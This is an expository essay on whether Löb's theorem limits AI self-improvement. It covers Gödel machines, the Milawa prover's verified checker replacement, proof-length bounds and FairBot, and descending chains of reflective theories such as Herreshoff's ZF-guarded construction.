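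Some writers argue that growth in capability is itself limited, but for reasons other than Löb's theorem. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) says in its subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis". It argues that if a successor is trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training would yield a copy of the predecessor. Zhang and colleagues attribute plateaus in self-improving language-model systems to unreliable self-evaluation and the damage from training on machine-made text. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, says that sustained acceleration depends on whether progress in AI research reinforces itself, how long each generation takes and what resources are available. One could measure all of these factors, and Löb's theorem doesn't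 help predict any of them.

### People face the same theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who first described the obstacle, say in a footnote to their paper that they aren't claiming the difficulty "will block AI". In the discussion under the paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a defender of the work suggested that people able to build an AI might solve the problem as a side effect of doing something else.

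Their paper also points out that humans are in the same position. A mathematician who works in ZFC can't prove in ZFC that all its theorems are true, yet mathematics has advanced since 1931. Teachers train students who surpass them, and engineers build machines that calculate better than they do, without a proof that the student or the machine will reason soundly. If lines 2 to 4 were enough to prevent improvement, they would have prevented all of this, at least among people who reason consistently.

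Someone could resist the comparison by claiming that people have a special insight into their own soundness. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see the truth of sentences that a given formal system can't prove, and so can't be machines. Grigoryan replies that people can do this only for systems weaker than their own, which they can examine from outside, and that a machine able to represent several systems can do the same. If Grigoryan is right, the theorem applies to people too.

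One participant in the same online discussion raised a better objection, that the Löb problem has little bearing on people because they don't modify themselves to such a large degree. This difference matters. Someone who picks up a bad habit of reasoning can still notice it with the rest of their mind or hear about it from colleagues, but a program that has rewritten its own error checking may have neither safeguard. The human case still shows that growth without a soundness proof is possible, which is enough to refute a ceiling, though it doesn't show how dangerous such growth would be in a machine.

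### Speed, knowledge, search and axioms

"Capability" covers several things that can grow separately, and Löb's theorem treats them differently.

First, a successor can be more capable than its parent just by being faster. Suppose the agent that guards a reservoir has six hours before the water spills over. Some combination of gate openings would prevent this, but the agent won't act without a proof that the combination works, and it needs 50 hours to find one. If an engineer replaces it with a successor that has the same axioms, goal and code but runs 1,000 times faster, the successor finds the proof in three minutes and opens the gates in time.

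The parent can't prove in its own theory that everything the successor proves is true. It can't prove this about itself either, or about a copy that runs 1,000 times slower. All three search for proofs in the same theory, so Löb's theorem applies equally to each. The theorem concerns which sentences have proofs, regardless of how long the proofs take to find, and a faster machine doesn't change which sentences those are.

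Speed alone may help less than one would expect. If a machine looks for proofs by trying every possibility, and has ten options at each step, then running 1,000 times faster lets it find proofs that are three steps longer. Search skill can matter far more. With ten options at each of 40 steps, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences to try, and a machine that tries a billion a second would need about 3 × 10²³ years. If the machine learns to recognize the two most promising options at each step, and the proof it needs lies among these, it has only about 1.1 trillion sequences to try, which takes 18 minutes with the same axioms and hardware.

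Löb's theorem doesn't limit growth that changes only the order in which a machine looks at candidate proofs. A machine that checks every proof before using it doesn't need to trust its new search method. If the method is bad, the machine wastes time or misses a proof, but the checker still rejects faulty proofs.

An agent gets most of its knowledge by observing the world. When the reservoir agent reads a gauge, it gains a premise that it could not have derived from its axioms, which lets it prove new things about today's water level. Someone in the discussion of the tiling paper remarked that any agent that takes in information about the world is constantly modifying itself. If the obstacle prevented unproved changes of this sort, the agent could not learn the water level from its gauge.

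There is a mathematical limit on how much a system can learn without outside input, but it doesn't come from Löb's theorem. Yampolskiy reports a result of Matthew Mahoney's about a program that repeatedly rewrites itself in isolation. Anyone who has the first version can reproduce the nth by running the process n times, so the first version and the number n fully describe the nth version. Writing n takes about log₂ n bits, so after a million rewrites the program has gained at most about 20 bits of information. However, this measure ignores the work of computing. A program that has worked out a million digits of π has gained hardly any information in this sense, though it can now immediately answer questions that used to take it a while. The limit also applies only while the system is isolated, and a single photograph from outside supplies far more than 20 bits.

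Growth in logical strength is different, because the system adopts new axioms and can then prove sentences that it couldn't prove before. An engineer can add stronger axioms, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the system from running with them, but the system can't prove beforehand that they are sound.

### What would stronger axioms add?

This gives the skeptic a better argument than the five-line one. Suppose a system accepts faster hardware, new data and better search methods after testing them, as engineers do, and requires proof only for new axioms. This policy seems reasonable, because a test can show that a program runs faster, but no finite number of tests can show that a theory has no false theorems. Yet such a system could never raise its logical strength.

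The same reason kept an agent using PA from approving a successor that uses PA+1. Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, points out that the system couldn't even prove the stronger theory consistent, because that would also prove its own theory consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

A theory can sometimes prove a weaker guarantee, that a new axiom won't introduce a contradiction if there wasn't one already. In 1938 Gödel showed this for adding the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, to standard set theory. But the guarantee is a poor guide to which axioms to adopt. PA can prove that if PA is consistent, it stays consistent after adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is false as far as anyone knows. PA can't prove the same about the true axiom "PA is consistent". If it could, PA with that axiom added would prove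 its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids for a consistent theory.

Stronger axioms let a system prove some exotic sentences that were out of reach, and they also shorten proofs of sentences that the weaker theory can already prove. Gödel announced this second effect in 1936, in what is now called the speed-up theorem. He compared first-order arithmetic, which is only about numbers, with second-order arithmetic, which is also about sets of numbers, and so on up through higher orders. He claimed that for every computable function f, there are infinitely many sentences that are provable at one order but whose shortest proof there has more than f(n) lines, where n is the number of lines in the sentence's shortest proof at the next order up. He published no proof, and Samuel Buss published the first full one in 1994.

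In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved a version for a single new axiom, which fits the case of a self-improving system better:

*Let T be a consistent formal theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let α be a sentence of its language that T does not prove. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a shortest proof of n symbols in T + α, and a shortest proof of more than f(n) symbols in T.*

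To prove the theorem, suppose it failed for some f. Then every theorem of T with an n-symbol proof in T + α would have a proof in T of at most f(n) symbols. Now take any sentence ψ. In T + α, the sentence "α or ψ" follows from α in a step or two, and we can compute the length m of that proof. If T proves "α or ψ", it must do so in at most f(m) symbols, so a machine could find out whether it does by checking every text up to that length. T proves "α or ψ" exactly when T plus the negation of α proves ψ, so the machine could determine, for any ψ, whether T plus the negation of α proves it. That theory is consistent, because T doesn't prove α, and it contains basic arithmetic. By 1936 Alonzo Church and J. Barkley Rosser had shown that no machine can do this for a theory like that.

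Since f can be any computable function, speed is not a general substitute for axioms. A computer 1,000 times faster can read or write proofs 1,000 times longer in the same time. A computer that doubled in speed every year could handle exponentially longer proofs, given enough years. But some theorems would still have short proofs in T + α that the faster machine, working in T, could not prove in any time its designers had allowed for.

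Not all the examples are as contrived as "α or ψ". In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos described a simple inference: if a property holds of 1, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of one particular, extremely large number. The proof takes about a page in second-order logic, which can reason about properties in general. In first-order logic, the number of symbols in the shortest proof is at least the value of a tower of exponents made of 65,536 twos, which is more than any physical computer could store.

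The speed-up theorem's limits matter just as much to the skeptic's case. It guarantees that some theorems have much shorter proofs in the stronger theory, but not that a working system would need any of those theorems. It also concerns only how long proofs are, not how hard they are to find. A new axiom gives a machine searching for proofs one more thing to try at every step, so a short proof could still be hard to find.

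The theorem doesn't require α to be true. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA also shortens some proofs by more than any computable function, though the resulting theory proves false sentences. A system that judged axioms only by how much they shortened its proofs would have no reason to prefer a true axiom over a false one.

A machine can also get much of the benefit of α without adopting it as an axiom. Whenever T + α proves ψ, T proves "if α, then ψ", and the proof is only slightly longer. A machine that reasons in T can therefore find everything that a machine that accepts α can find, about as quickly, but with "if α" in front of it. At the reservoir, when the machine that accepts α concludes that opening gate 3 will work, the machine that reasons in T would conclude a moment later that opening gate 3 will work if α is true. If it may act only on what it has proved outright,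 it will leave the gate shut. It has done nearly the same reasoning but won't rely on α, so even here the limit on what it can do comes from a rule about trust. This doesn't settle whether it could have good grounds for relying on α without a proof.

The skeptic can still claim a ceiling on logical strength, but only for systems that refuse every unproved axiom. The height of the ceiling depends on the axioms a system starts with. A system that started with Peano arithmetic could not prove that all Goodstein sequences end, but one that started with Lean's logic would already have stronger axioms than almost all of mathematics has needed.

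## What can a machine that demands proof still change about itself?

A proof-gated machine changes itself only after proving that the change meets a stated criterion. If Löb's theorem obstructs any kind of self-improvement, it should obstruct this kind. How much it restricts the machine depends on the criterion, and some criteria let the machine replace nearly everything except its axioms.

The best-known design for such a machine is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003).

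### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs. One is a problem solver, possibly a poor one, that deals with the environment. The other searches for proofs, reasoning from axioms about the hardware, the environment (as far as the designers know it), the machine's own initial software, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Software can contain a full description of itself, just as a program can print its own code.

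The searcher looks for a switch program, which may rewrite any of the software, together with a proof of a "target theorem" about it. The target theorem states that running the switch program at time t gives higher utility than leaving the software alone and continuing the search. Once the searcher has such a proof, a simple subroutine checks whether t has passed. If it hasn't, the subroutine changes a particular bit from 0 to 1, which nothing else in the design can do, then waits until t and hands control to the switch program.

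The option of leaving the software alone includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore better than waiting for another one, which is why Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. His proof assumes that the axioms are consistent.

The initial searcher runs small programs that generate proofs, rather than going through all proofs in order of length. It assigns each program a probability, which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, a program with probability P runs for at most 2ⁱ × P steps. In phase 10, for example, a program with probability 1/4 gets 256 steps, and one with probability 1/1,024 gets a single step. The whole search takes roughly 1/P times as long as running only the program that finds the needed proof. Schmidhuber calls this optimal because the factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, but it can be enormous.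 With ten instructions to choose from, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. He therefore puts much of his hope in the machine's ability to rewrite the searcher itself.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove", and that one can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks humans can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. That seems to underestimate people, who adopt many improvements after trying them. A person who accepts stronger axioms than the machine may also have a proof that the machine lacks.

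Schmidhuber still lists many possible changes. The machine might spend more of its time on the problem solver and less on the search. It might double the speed of a subroutine, which could be easy to justify because the switch takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime. A machine with a 100-year lifetime might spend ten years building faster hardware. It could even replace its utility function, if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. Before working out the best route, the agent can prove that it should leave now.

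Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, object that the Gödel machine stays within the "deductive closure" of its starting axioms, the set of sentences that follow from them. This objection is roughly right about logical strength but overstated. They say the machine may replace axioms only with theorems it derives from them, but Schmidhuber gives this kind of replacement as an example, not a rule. His machine also has an instruction that turns the current contents of its memory, including its inputs, into theorems, so it can learn things its axioms never implied.

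### Refusing a slightly different searcher

Schmidhuber lists the changes the machine may make if it finds the proofs, but Fallenstein and Soares argue that for many changes it won't find them. They treat the Gödel machine as a version of their agent with a clever suggester, a verifier and a fallback policy. The fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine, so doing nothing counts as the machine rewriting itself into an identical copy.

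Suppose the machine considers a rewrite that only changes the order in which the searcher tries proofs. It can't justify the rewrite by arguing that the new version will make further changes only after proving them useful, and that those changes will therefore be useful. The step from "proved useful" to "useful" is the soundness schema again, this time for target theorems, and the machine can't prove it in its own theory.

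Even such a small change is hard to justify, although the new version is so much like the old, because the two may find different proofs first and then rewrite themselves in different ways. If the theory were inconsistent, it would have proofs of false target theorems, and the new searcher might find one of these before the old searcher would have. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove that its theory is consistent.

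Fallenstein and Soares find another difficulty in the target theorem's comparison. To prove that a rewrite beats carrying on, the machine has to show that carrying on wouldn't turn out even better. But if the theory is inconsistent, the unchanged machine could "prove" that any rewrite is useful, and by luck it might adopt the best policy there is. The theory can't rule this out, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove any given action strictly better than its fallback. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem, which requires only that the rewrite be no worse than carrying on. This doesn't help much, because the rewrite would still have to match the best policy in the case where the unchanged machine happens to adopt it.

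Their conclusion looks too strong for some simple cases. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where the best behavior is to press a lever repeatedly, while the machine's initial software is busy with a long setup phase that earns nothing. Each moment without a press loses reward that no later policy or lucky accident can recover, so the machine should be able to prove that it ought to start pressing now.

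The machine may also be able to approve some changes to its searcher. If a new subroutine gives the same outputs as the old one in half the time, the machine can prove this from the two pieces of code. It may then be able to prove that the new version will go through the same steps as the old one, only sooner. If the theory is inconsistent, any good or bad effects this would have had on the old version would also occur in the new one. As long as acting sooner does no harm, the new version does at least as well, and the argument doesn't assume that the theory's theorems are true.

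Asked whether later rewrites might be destructive, Schmidhuber replies that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful given all the later changes it leads to. He is right about any rewrite that passes this test. But the test is so hard to pass because the proof must cover what later versions will do on the basis of proofs that nobody has found yet.

### Absolute and relative licenses

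The rewrite that only saves time suggests a different criterion. An absolute license for a change is a proof that the successor will achieve the goal, or at least that whatever it does will serve the goal. A relative license is a proof that whatever the new version accepts, the present version would accept too. For a machine that acts on proofs, the two are related like this, where each line covers every sentence φ that matters to the machine's actions:

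1. If the new version accepts a proof of φ, the present version would accept some proof of φ.
2. If the present version would accept some proof of φ, then φ is true.
3. If the new version accepts a proof of φ, then φ is true.

The relative license is line 1. The absolute license needs line 3. The machine can derive line 3 from line 1 only by using line 2, the soundness schema for its own theory.

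Line 1 states that for every text the new checker accepts, the old checker accepts some text that ends in the same formula. This is a claim about two programs, not about whether the formulas are true. Even a fairly weak theory can prove many claims of this kind, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from doing so.

A person who already trusts the present version can supply line 2 and infer line 3, so for that person the relative license is as good as an absolute one. The machine can't complete the argument, but it doesn't have to if its rule for changing itself requires only line 1.

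The relative license prevents a new checker from accepting too much, but a checker that rejects every proof would still pass. Designers would have to add another requirement, such as a proof that the new checker can still establish everything the old one could. That proof would also compare two programs, so it wouldn't need the schema either.

### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

The theorem prover Milawa, which Jared Davis built for his 2009 doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, already operates under a relative license. Its core, or kernel, is 1,700 lines of Lisp code, according to Davis and Myreen's *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015). The first 800 lines define a proof checker that accepts only proofs written out in full using the basic rules of Milawa's logic. Most of these rules are about as simple as the one that allows a step from B to "A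 or B".

Proofs written this way are very long. In one of Davis and Myreen's examples, a function searches a list for a given item, and Milawa must prove that the function always finishes. It does because each step shortens the list. Milawa's user interface settled the last two goals in about 0.04 seconds, but the full proofs take up 3.4 million "conses", the ordered pairs in which Lisp stores data. The proof of a lemma that a list is always larger than any item in it takes up 4.7 million.

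To avoid this, the kernel has a "switch" command, which replaces the checker with a new one that a user has written. The user must first prove what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim (line 1 above), which says that whenever the new checker accepts something as a proof of a formula, there is a full proof of that formula that the initial checker would accept.

Suppose a new checker allows a single step from "A or B" to "B or A", which the basic rules reach only in several steps. To prove the fidelity claim, the user describes a recipe that turns any such shortcut into basic steps. By induction on the length of a proof, every proof with shortcuts then has a full version that uses only basic steps. J Strother Moore stresses in *Milawa*, the abstract of a talk about Davis's work, that the full proof doesn't have to be generated, because Davis has proved that it exists. Weaver's machine,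 by contrast, had to fetch and check its assistant's proof even when it could already predict the result.

Milawa goes through ten such replacements when it starts up, which take it from the initial checker to what Davis and Myreen call level 11:

| Level | What the checker newly accepts as a single step |
|---|---|
| 2 | Rules about "and", "or" and "not" |
| 3 | Rules about basic functions |
| 4–9 | Further derived rules |
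| 10 | Conditional rewriting, which replaces an expression with an equal one when stated conditions hold |
| 11 | Tactics, which are whole procedures for finding proofs |

The later checkers accept shorter proofs. At the top level, a user can submit the kind of rewriting step that took the interface a fraction of a second, without expanding it into millions of pairs. The axioms never change, so the later checkers are logically no stronger than the first, but they make it practical to check proofs that the first could have accepted only in principle.

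According to the project page at Kookamara, the finished theorem prover found the fidelity proofs, including those for the intermediate checkers, and wrote them in a form that the initial checker could verify. The most advanced version thus produced the proofs needed to install it, and nobody had to trust it while it did so.

An absolute guarantee for Milawa had to come from outside the system. In an earlier paper also titled *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis used HOL4, a theorem prover with a considerably stronger logic, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows this logic, and that the program which runs the kernel executes it correctly. Milawa's logic includes induction up to ε₀, the ordinal from Gentzen's consistency proof, so they needed HOL4 to prove that descending sequences of ordinals below ε₀ always end. They found mistakes in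 Milawa's code, but none that would have let it prove a false statement.

The theorem covers every possible use of the switch command, but Milawa can't prove it. A checker that accepts every formula is faithful exactly when every formula has a proof, which means that Milawa's logic is inconsistent. Milawa would therefore install this checker if it found a proof of its own inconsistency. To certify in advance that it will install only faithful checkers, Milawa would have to prove "if this logic proves its own inconsistency, then it is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, Milawa can prove that statement only if it can also prove that its logic is inconsistent.

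Milawa can therefore install each new checker once it has a proof of that checker's fidelity claim, but it can't certify its switching rule for all future cases. It can prove the weaker claim that a new version will install only checkers that the present version could also have installed. If the new checker accepts a proof of a later checker's fidelity claim, the present checker would accept a full proof of the same claim.

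### An untrusted proposer and a trusted checker

A machine can often change how it searches for proofs without first proving that the change is safe, provided that a separate part checks the proofs. The search program can be any program, because nothing it proposes takes effect until the checker accepts a proof. Fallenstein and Soares build their agent this way. Gödel machines have a similar division, since their instructions for extending a proof prevent the searcher from inserting an incorrect step.

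Davis and Myreen say the same arrangement is common in software for mathematical proof. A solver may be a huge parallel program written for speed, with little thought for reliability, as long as a simple program can check its proofs. HOL Light, a prover whose design they admire, has only about 400 lines of critical code.

With this division, the machine can replace its proposer any number of times without proving anything about the replacement, which could be a neural network that nobody understands. The relative license holds automatically, because an unchanged checker accepts exactly what it accepted before.

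The proposer still has some influence, because it chooses among the actions that pass. If the criterion is "at least as good as doing nothing", the checker would accept actions that are barely better than nothing, and a malicious proposer could offer only those. The designers also have to ensure that the proposer can't overwrite the checker's memory. This may require a proof about the code that separates the proposer from the checker, but not about the proposer's reasoning.

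A machine can easily prove that a successor with a trusted checker will act only on valid proofs in T. But to conclude that those actions will serve the goal, it still needs the soundness schema for T. A short checker makes it easier to prove that the code follows T's rules, but it doesn't help prove that T's theorems are true.

### One rule for internal acts and another for external ones

A designer could try to combine the two licenses by applying one to internal acts and the other to external acts. The machine might need only a relative license to rewrite its own checker, but a proof about the reservoir before it could open a floodgate. It could then keep improving its checker without running into the Löbian obstacle.

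In the tiling paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider a split criterion like this one and object that the boundary between self-modification and external action is easy to get around. Building a separate machine out of spare parts is an external act, yet the new machine could do whatever a rewritten version of the old one could. If the rule for self-modification is stricter, the machine can leave its own code alone and build a separate agent under the looser rule. This is one reason for their naturalistic principle, which treats building a successor like any other action.

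The force of this objection depends on the external rule. A machine that must prove that every external act serves the goal can't simply build an unsafe agent. It is more likely to have the opposite problem, being allowed to speed up its own checker but not to build a separate machine with the same checker. That would be a strange restriction for a machine that ought to be able to run on several computers. The loophole is real if the rule requires less, such as a proof about only the immediate effects of an act.

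Another way to loosen the rule is to let the machine assume its own consistency. It would take an action whenever its theory T proves "if T is consistent, this action will work". This helps with one kind of goal, where a finite calculation would reveal any failure, such as "the simulated reservoir never overflows". If such a statement were false, T would prove it false, so a consistent T can't also prove it true. A machine that may assume T is consistent can therefore approve a successor that acts on ordinary proofs in T.

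But the machine can't approve a successor that uses the same loosened rule. A participant in the online discussion *AI reflection problem* pointed out that such a machine could copy its theorem prover, but not the decision rule that allows it to copy the theorem prover. The successor would act on proofs in T plus the assumption that T is consistent. To approve it, the parent would have to prove that this larger theory is consistent, which it can't do from the consistency of T alone, so the loosened rule allows only one generation of successors.

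### Does a limit on proof length help?

Real machines have to stop searching for proofs at some point. Suppose a successor will act only on proofs of at most n characters, for some fixed n. Löb's theorem, as it stands, concerns proofs of any length, so the parent has a better chance of proving that it can trust this successor.

For every sentence φ and every fixed n, PA does prove "if φ has a proof of at most n characters, then φ". PA can check any single proof, and only finitely many texts are that short, so it could in principle check them all. This method is useless in practice because, with 100 different characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts of a million characters.

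PA has a much shorter proof. It can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, though Tarski's theorem prevents it from defining truth for all its sentences at once. A proof of at most n characters can contain only sentences of limited complexity. PA can therefore show that the axioms in such a proof are true and that every step preserves truth, so the conclusion is true.

PA can use the same method to prove that any given finite collection of its axioms is sound. PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for each property its language can express, but each proof uses only finitely many. PA can't combine these results into the single statement that all finite collections of its axioms are sound, because it would then have its whole soundness schema.

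In 1986 Pavel Pudlák worked out bounds on how long the proofs this method needs are in a basic case, the statement that no PA proof of n or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction. The length of PA's shortest proof of this statement grows at most like some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and at least like some small positive power of n. Such a proof is far shorter than one that checks every text of up to n symbols, but the parent may still need longer proofs than it allows its successor.

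If the cost were exactly n², for example, a parent that could handle proofs of 10¹⁶ characters could approve a successor with a limit of 10⁸. That successor could approve one with a limit of 10,000, which could approve one with a limit of 100. The chain would run down even though all the machines used the same axioms. (A cost below n would avoid this, and Pudlák's lower bound doesn't exclude it.)

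The parent might instead look for one short proof that covers every limit at once, with the number left open. Here Löb's theorem returns. Critch proves a version for proofs of limited length, measured in characters so that nobody can hide an enormous formula on a single line. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose a theory proves the following for all k at once:

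*If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).*

Critch showed that the theory then proves p(k) itself for every k above some point. When p doesn't depend on k, this is the ordinary Löb's theorem, because a proof of any length falls under the limit for some large enough k. A theory can therefore have a general guarantee about bounded proofs only where it could already prove nearly everything the guarantee was supposed to deliver.

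Critch uses the theorem to predict what happens when two copies of a program called FairBot play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each copy can read the other's code and searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch says he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and that without hints all of them got it wrong at first. They expected each copy to wait for the other, so that both searches would end without a proof and both copies would defect.

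Two copies of FairBot cooperate if k, their limit on proof length, is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". The code guarantees that if p(k) has a short enough proof, each copy will find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. That is the condition in Critch's theorem, so p(k) holds for all large enough k. Löb's theorem therefore still applies when proof length is limited, though in this case it helps the programs cooperate.

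### What the two licenses permit

Much of the software a machine might improve doesn't reason. A file reader or an encryption library doesn't act on proofs of its own, so the machine can prove that a new version has some desired property without having to assume that any system's future theorems will be true.

Proofs of this kind can take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Davis and Myreen rely on another example, Jitawa, the program that runs Milawa's kernel. Its 8,200 lines of machine code have a correctness proof in HOL4, but another 200 lines, which set aside memory before the main code takes over, have no such proof. These proofs establish specific properties, for instance that a file reader never crashes with a memory error, whatever file it opens. That wouldn't show that the software does everything its users want, but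 a machine that demands proof before replacing a component could use such a result.

A proof about hardware can cover only a model of it. Davis and Myreen's theorem about Milawa relies on a mathematical description of part of the x86 instruction set, and they don't prove that a real chip behaves as described. A machine that moves to a faster computer has to assume that the new hardware matches its model, but it already makes the same assumption about the computer it is running on.

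The table applies both licenses to a machine that reasons in a theory T. It assumes that the successor will act on proofs of any length that the machine can't inspect beforehand.

| Change | Relative license | Absolute license |
|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | Available, given a proof that the hardware, as modeled, runs the same program correctly | Not available, because the successor acts on proofs in T and the machine lacks T's soundness schema |
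| New proposer | Available with no proof about the proposer's reasoning, if the proposer can't alter the checker | Not available, because the unchanged checker still needs the schema for T |
| New checker, same axioms | Available, given a proof that the new checker accepts only what the present one could prove, as in Milawa | Not available, for the same reason |
| New axioms | Available only if T already proves them | Not available if the new theory is at least as strong as T |

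## Can trust be passed down a chain of successors without loss of logical strength?

A relative license lets a machine replace its checker any number of times, but gives it no assurance that the new version's actions will serve the goal. The chain from PA+3 down to PA gives that assurance, but it ends at PA. Three constructions described in 2013 have chains that never end. The tiling paper presents one by Marcello Herreshoff and one by Benja Fallenstein, and Weaver's paper on rational agency, written in response, presents a third.

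The tiling paper wants four things from an agent that reasons by proof:

- **Indefinite tiling.** It can approve successors without end, and their theories never sink below some fixed level.
- **Coherent quantified belief.** If it has proved that it could prove φ(n) for every number n, it can conclude that φ(n) holds for every n.
- **Reflective trust.** If it has proved that it could prove a sentence, it can rely on the sentence without working through the proof.
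- **Naturalistic trust.** It can do the same when another machine, which it knows to reason correctly in the same theory, has the proof.

The constructions can only come close to meeting the second demand, because meeting it as stated would turn Weaver's example about the codes of proofs of 0 = 1 into a proof of the theory's own consistency.

### An endless list of theories

Suppose there is an endless list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, where each contains PA and the soundness schema for the next. No theory contains its own soundness schema, and a parent can always hand over to a successor that uses the next theory. The definition is circular because each theory's axioms refer to a theory defined later in the list. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* resolves this circularity by showing that exactly one sequence fits such a definition.

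Every theory on the list is inconsistent. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a blog post from December 2013, explains why briefly. The theories are so alike that T₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising every index by one. So T₀ proves that T₁ can prove whatever T₀ can, and that whatever T₁ proves is true. From these two facts, T₀ can prove its own soundness.

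A more careful argument avoids rewriting proofs. Let S be PA with the extra axiom "at least one theory on the list is consistent", and reason in S:

1. Let Tₙ be a consistent theory on the list.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because that is one instance of the soundness schema.
3. So Tₙ proves that at least one theory on the list is consistent. It also contains PA, so it proves every axiom of S.
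4. A contradiction in S would then be a contradiction in Tₙ, which has none. So S is consistent.

S proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem S is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the axiom that S adds to it, which means PA proves that every theory on the list is inconsistent. Since PA is sound, this is true.

Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit the general result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. It rules out every computable list for which PA can prove, for all n at once, that Tₙ proves the next theory consistent. Step 2 needs a proof for all n at once because the argument in S must work for an arbitrary n. The result doesn't rule out a list for which PA can prove each link separately but not all of them together.

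### A guard borrowed from set theory

Herreshoff's repair puts a condition, or guard, in front of each axiom. The guard mentions ZF, which is ZFC set theory without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice. Tₙ now consists of PA and, for each formula φ(x), the axiom:

*If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every number x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).*

For any particular n, PA can prove that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Tₙ can then drop the guard, so it has the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. But PA can't prove that no number codes such a proof, because that would prove ZF consistent, and ZF is far stronger than PA. The argument against the first list therefore fails at step 2.

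A parent approves its successor as in the ordinary chain. If the parent reasons in T₀, it only has to check that 0 doesn't code a contradiction in ZF before it can infer that whatever its successor proves in T₁ about the floodgates is true. The successor can approve a machine that uses T₂ in the same way.

Each successor is still weaker than the one before it, because Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ can't. But every theory in the chain is at least as strong as PA+k for every finite k. Tₙ contains the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, which includes PA, so Tₙ also contains PA's schema and is at least as strong as PA+1. The same is true of Tₙ₊₁, which makes Tₙ at least as strong as PA+2, and the argument repeats for each later level. The thousandth successor can still prove that all Goodstein sequences end, so it could install the program that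 the last agent in the ordinary chain had to reject.

The proof that these theories are consistent is carried out in ZF. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction in it. The guard fails at n, so the extra axioms of Tₙ add nothing and Tₙ amounts to PA. The guard holds at every smaller number, so Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA+1, Tₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and T₀ to PA+n. ZF proves that PA+n is consistent for every n. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent then T₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if T₀ is inconsistent then ZF is consistent.

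Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZF would prove this, since the derivation of the contradiction can be checked in ZF, and from it ZF would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are all the later theories, since T₀ proves everything they prove.

The logician Albert Visser had found this kind of chain 25 years earlier, and the version of his chain that Łełyk and Walsh give also has a guard about ZF. His paper, *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988), is a case study of what its abstract calls ungroundedness. PA+1 adds PA's soundness schema to PA, a theory one has already accepted. A descending chain has no such base. In Visser's words, it rests "on presumption", because each theory contains the claim that the next is sound and there is no last theory.

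### The false theorem

T₀ is consistent, but it isn't sound. It proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is false as far as anyone knows.

The proof resembles the argument against the first list. Let Z be the sentence "ZF is consistent", which amounts to saying that every number passes the guard. Let S′ be PA with two extra axioms: Z, and "at least one theory on the list does not refute Z". Reason in S′:

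1. Let Tₙ be a theory on the list that doesn't refute Z. Then Tₙ + Z is consistent.
2. Since Z holds, n passes the guard, and Tₙ has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. One instance is "if Tₙ₊₁ refutes Z, then Z is false".
3. So Tₙ + Z proves that Tₙ₊₁ doesn't refute Z, and with that it proves every axiom of S′.
4. So S′ is consistent.

S′ has again proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. PA + Z therefore proves that every theory on the list, including T₁, refutes Z. A machine that reasons in T₀ can then argue that if Z were true, T₁ would refute it, and since T₁'s theorems are true, Z would be false. So T₀ refutes Z.

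T₀ therefore proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, but it also proves, for each specific number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number doesn't code one. These results don't contradict each other, because T₀ doesn't prove which number codes the contradiction. But T₀'s axioms can hold only in structures with extra "infinite" numbers, so they can't all be true of the ordinary natural numbers.

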